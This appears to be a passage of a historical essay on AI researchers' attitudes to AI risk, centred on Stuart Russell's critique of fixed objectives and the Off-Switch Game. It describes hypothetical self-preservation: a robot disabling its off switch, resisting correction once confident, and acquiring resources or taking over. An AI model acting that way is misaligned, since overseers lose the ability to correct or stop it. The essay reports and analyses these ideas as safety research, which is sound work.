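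After months of emails and phone calls, members of the AAAI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) considered the two situations very different. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a powerful new technique and had recently paused some of their research, while AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own scientists called "somewhat disappointing".

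The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. One of its three subgroups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The other two studied nearer-term problems, such as privacy, malicious software that learns about its victims, legal liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems, and robots that appear to care about people. Panel members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

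Horvitz and Selman explained the panel's comfort by citing the field's slow progress and doubts about an intelligence explosion, but they didn't argue for either in detail. They didn't give a definition of intelligence as a reason, or discuss what would happen if a very capable system had a badly chosen objective.

Individual researchers gave similar or more personal reasons. The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers admitted that on some days the technology he worked on scared "the daylights" out of him. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers (2006) imagined that his laboratory built a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and everyone went to celebrate without turning it off. If the AI thought a million times faster than a person, it would have had over 8,200 years to itself by noon on Monday. He didn't worry much because he thought it would most likely have gone insane from boredom. If it hadn't,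 it might destroy humanity, deliberately or by accident, or it might leave.

Kuipers thus accepted that a very capable machine could have almost any goal. His reassurance depended on the assumption that the machine would get bored, as humans do, but nothing in the definition of a rational agent implies that it would.

The philosopher Huw Price wrote in the New York Times that people should study the dangers of superintelligent machines. In *Is AI scary?*, Eyal Dechter (2013) replied that he was "not remotely worried". He had spent many months working on an AI algorithm, and he said this experience informed his pessimism about such machines. His pessimism was about how hard AI is to build rather than the goals it would have.

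Russell collected more of these reactions in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he answers fourteen objections, most of them from AI researchers. Four concern whether or when human-level AI will arrive, including one that compares AI risk to overpopulation on Mars. Others are that the critics are Luddites, that people should trust the experts, and that talk of risk is bad for funding. Only one clearly denies logical separation, by claiming that more intelligent people tend to have better goals and so superintelligent machines will too. None of the fourteen relies on a definition of intelligence. Russell chose the objections and was arguing against them, so the list may not represent his colleagues fairly, but it fits what the panel and Dechter wrote.

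Definitions may still have had an effect. People seldom cite a shared assumption as a reason, because nobody around them questions it. Russell thought the field had made such an assumption about objectives.

### Russell's diagnosis

In November 2014 the website Edge published a conversation about the dangers of AI. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier opened it with *The Myth Of AI* (2014), arguing that fear of superintelligent machines was a kind of religion. He thought the real danger came from devices that can do physical harm. If cheap drones start killing people at random, he argued, it hardly matters whether teenagers or an AI sent them. Several scientists responded, and MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) complained that some of them misunderstood the standard argument for AI risk and had probably not had time to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

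Russell took that argument seriously in his response. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes the central passage, where he wrote that the main concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not machines becoming conscious. A human designer specifies what counts as quality, and that specification may not match human values. A capable system will also have reasons to keep itself running and to acquire resources, as Omohundro had argued.

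Russell added a mathematical reason why a small omission can do great harm. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a city might let a system choose the routes, speeds and starting times of its rubbish lorries to minimise spending on fuel and wages. Because the objective leaves out noise, the system will start the lorries at 3 a.m. if avoiding traffic saves a few pence per street, however many people they wake up. A more capable system controls more variables, so its designers have more chances to forget one that matters.

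Russell developed the criticism in his answer to Edge's 2015 question, where he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI researchers had worked hard on improving how machines make decisions, and when a machine did something foolish, they could say that its decisions were excellent and only its utility function was wrong. Russell asked why that wasn't the AI system's fault, since people would blame him if he behaved that way.

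Russell makes this case at length in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and summarizes it in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022). He calls the usual approach the *standard model*, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He thinks the field went wrong by taking a reasonable definition of human intelligence and applying it to machines. His slides for a 2019 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, show the human and machine versions side by side. In the human version, people are intelligent to the extent that they can be expected to achieve their own objectives. This works for people because they already have objectives. Somebody has to give a machine its objectives, so it can be highly intelligent under the same definition while doing something nobody wants.

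Russell's alternative, which Russell (2019) gave in the New York Times, replaces the machine's objectives with people's.

| | Standard model | Russell's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What a machine should be | Intelligent, to the degree that what it does "can be expected to achieve its objectives" | Beneficial, to the degree that what it does "can be expected to achieve our objectives" |
| Whose objectives count | The machine's, which people put into it | People's |
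| Does the machine know them? | Yes, exactly | Only partly, so it has to learn |

The second definition describes beneficial machines rather than intelligent ones. A good dishwasher is beneficial by this standard without being intelligent, and a brilliant machine could be harmful. Russell was proposing the definition as a new aim for AI researchers. He still accepted that a machine can be intelligent without having good goals, which is why he wanted good goals to be part of what the field tries to build.

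### How uncertainty changes the coffee robot's choice

In his exchange with LeCun, Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and so disables anyone who might switch it off. Designers could try to forbid this, but he preferred to change what the robot is trying to do. Russell proposed three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realize human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. Such a robot doesn't want coffee. It wants its owner to get what she wants, and her behaviour in the morning suggests that this is often coffee. (If its owner is English, Russell adds, it will learn that tea is desirable in all circumstances.)

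*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyzes when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan. It can carry out the plan at once and prevent any interference, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off. Carrying out the plan is worth some amount, *U*, to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The person can tell whether *U* is positive, but the robot may not know.

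Suppose the robot plans to fetch coffee. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner would like some, which would be worth 10 to her. But it has overheard something about an operation, and thinks there is a 20% chance that she mustn't drink anything today, in which case the coffee would be worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits and she always decides correctly, she gets the coffee when it is good for her and stops the robot when it isn't, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because if she pressed it, the robot would learn that she mustn't have the coffee.

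The result changes if the robot is certain or if the owner makes mistakes. In the table, a mistake means stopping the robot when the coffee would be good for her or letting it continue when the coffee would be bad for her.

| What the robot believes | How often she decides wrongly | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee is certainly worth 10 | Never | 10 | 10 | Either |
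| Coffee is certainly worth 10 | 10% of the time | 10 | 9 | Disables the switch |
| 80% chance of 10, 20% chance of −20 | Never | 4 | 8 | Waits |
| 80% chance of 10, 20% chance of −20 | 10% of the time | 4 | 6.8 | Waits |
| 80% chance of 10, 20% chance of −20 | Half the time | 4 | 2 | Disables the switch |

The certain robot resembles the one in Russell's original example. It has nothing to learn from its owner, so even a small chance that she will stop it by mistake is a reason to disable the switch. The uncertain robot waits as long as she decides wrongly less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her.

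They also point out that a robot shouldn't always defer. For example, if a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

The design has a safety weakness, because the robot's reason to keep the switch shrinks towards zero as it becomes more certain what the owner wants. This does no harm if the robot is right, but if it has confidently learned the wrong thing, it will resist correction when she most needs to correct it.

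People's choices can easily mislead a machine that tries to learn their preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed people always act rationally would conclude that the player wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine might gradually shape them into preferences that are easier to satisfy. A machine that serves many people has to decide what to do when they disagree. Russell presents these as open research problems, and he doubts that anyone could stop a malicious person from building a machine that pursues a fixed goal.

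### How well the diagnosis fits the history

Other fields besides AI also used the standard model. Russell traces it to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. He adds that control theorists minimise a cost function, economists maximise utility and statisticians minimise a loss function, and all of them take the objective as given. In most of this work the assumption does little harm. Economists usually study people who already have preferences. An engineer who writes a bad cost function for a refinery can see the poor results and rewrite it. The assumption becomes dangerous only when a machine is so capable that nobody can correct it in time, and most AI researchers thought such machines were very far off or impossible.

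People had seen the problem long before the textbook. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), was thinking about Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had become better than Samuel by playing against itself. Wiener warned that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He compared the danger to the sorcerer's apprentice. Russell credits Marvin Minsky with the example of a machine that takes over the planet to calculate more digits of pi.

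Russell said that researchers read Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, thought it sounded right, "and then they just go back to work". He offered several possible explanations, including inertia and defensiveness, but they have little to do with how anyone defined intelligence. He compared his colleagues to Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

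Russell's career also complicates his diagnosis. He was already uneasy about controlling very intelligent machines in 1994, when he was finishing the textbook, although he didn't yet understand why control might fail. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose ancestors might have done better not to produce humans. Yet the textbook's definition stayed the same, and the cleaning robot stayed in a footnote. Omohundro and Yudkowsky used very similar definitions and reached alarming conclusions years before Russell published his diagnosis. Readers of the same definition can evidently differ over whether to worry about the objective or take it for granted.

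By 2014 there was a large literature on AGI risk, mostly outside mainstream AI. Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville surveyed it in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), which has more than 300 references. They sorted the proposals into actions by society (such as regulation), external constraints (such as confining the machine), and designs that make the machine itself safe. They thought human-like designs and value learning were the most promising long-term approaches. Russell's proposal is a form of value learning and resembles both Dewey's value learners and Yudkowsky's 2001 design.

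The survey also left out goals, defining AGI as performing at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave two reasons to expect catastrophe. One was a sudden leap in the number or intelligence of AGIs, which the AAAI panel had doubted. The other, which required no leap, was that companies would replace workers with machines to save money and people would hand over more and more decisions, until it became very hard to take the machines out of service, even if they no longer obeyed. The panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion doesn't answer this second argument, and slow progress would only delay the outcome it describes.

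In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that in 2008 and 2009 the warnings "came from outside AI", and that researchers found them too alarmist and perhaps overhyped. He says that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because of progress in machine perception. After more than fifty years, computers were beginning to see and hear, so researchers could connect their existing planning and reasoning methods to the real world.

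Over those five years, the rational agent remained the standard definition of intelligence, but capable machines came to seem closer. This is one participant's account, but it is strong evidence that how close AGI seemed affected mainstream opinion more than the definition did.

Russell's diagnosis better explains what researchers worked on. A field that takes the objective as given will produce many algorithms for achieving objectives and few for finding out what they should be, whether or not its members are worried. His criticism also gave mainstream researchers a problem they could study with familiar tools. He had worked since 1998 on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior, and the off-switch game grew out of an extension of it. Selman's list of ways for AI researchers to make their systems safer included "Friendly AI by design", which he credited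 to Russell.
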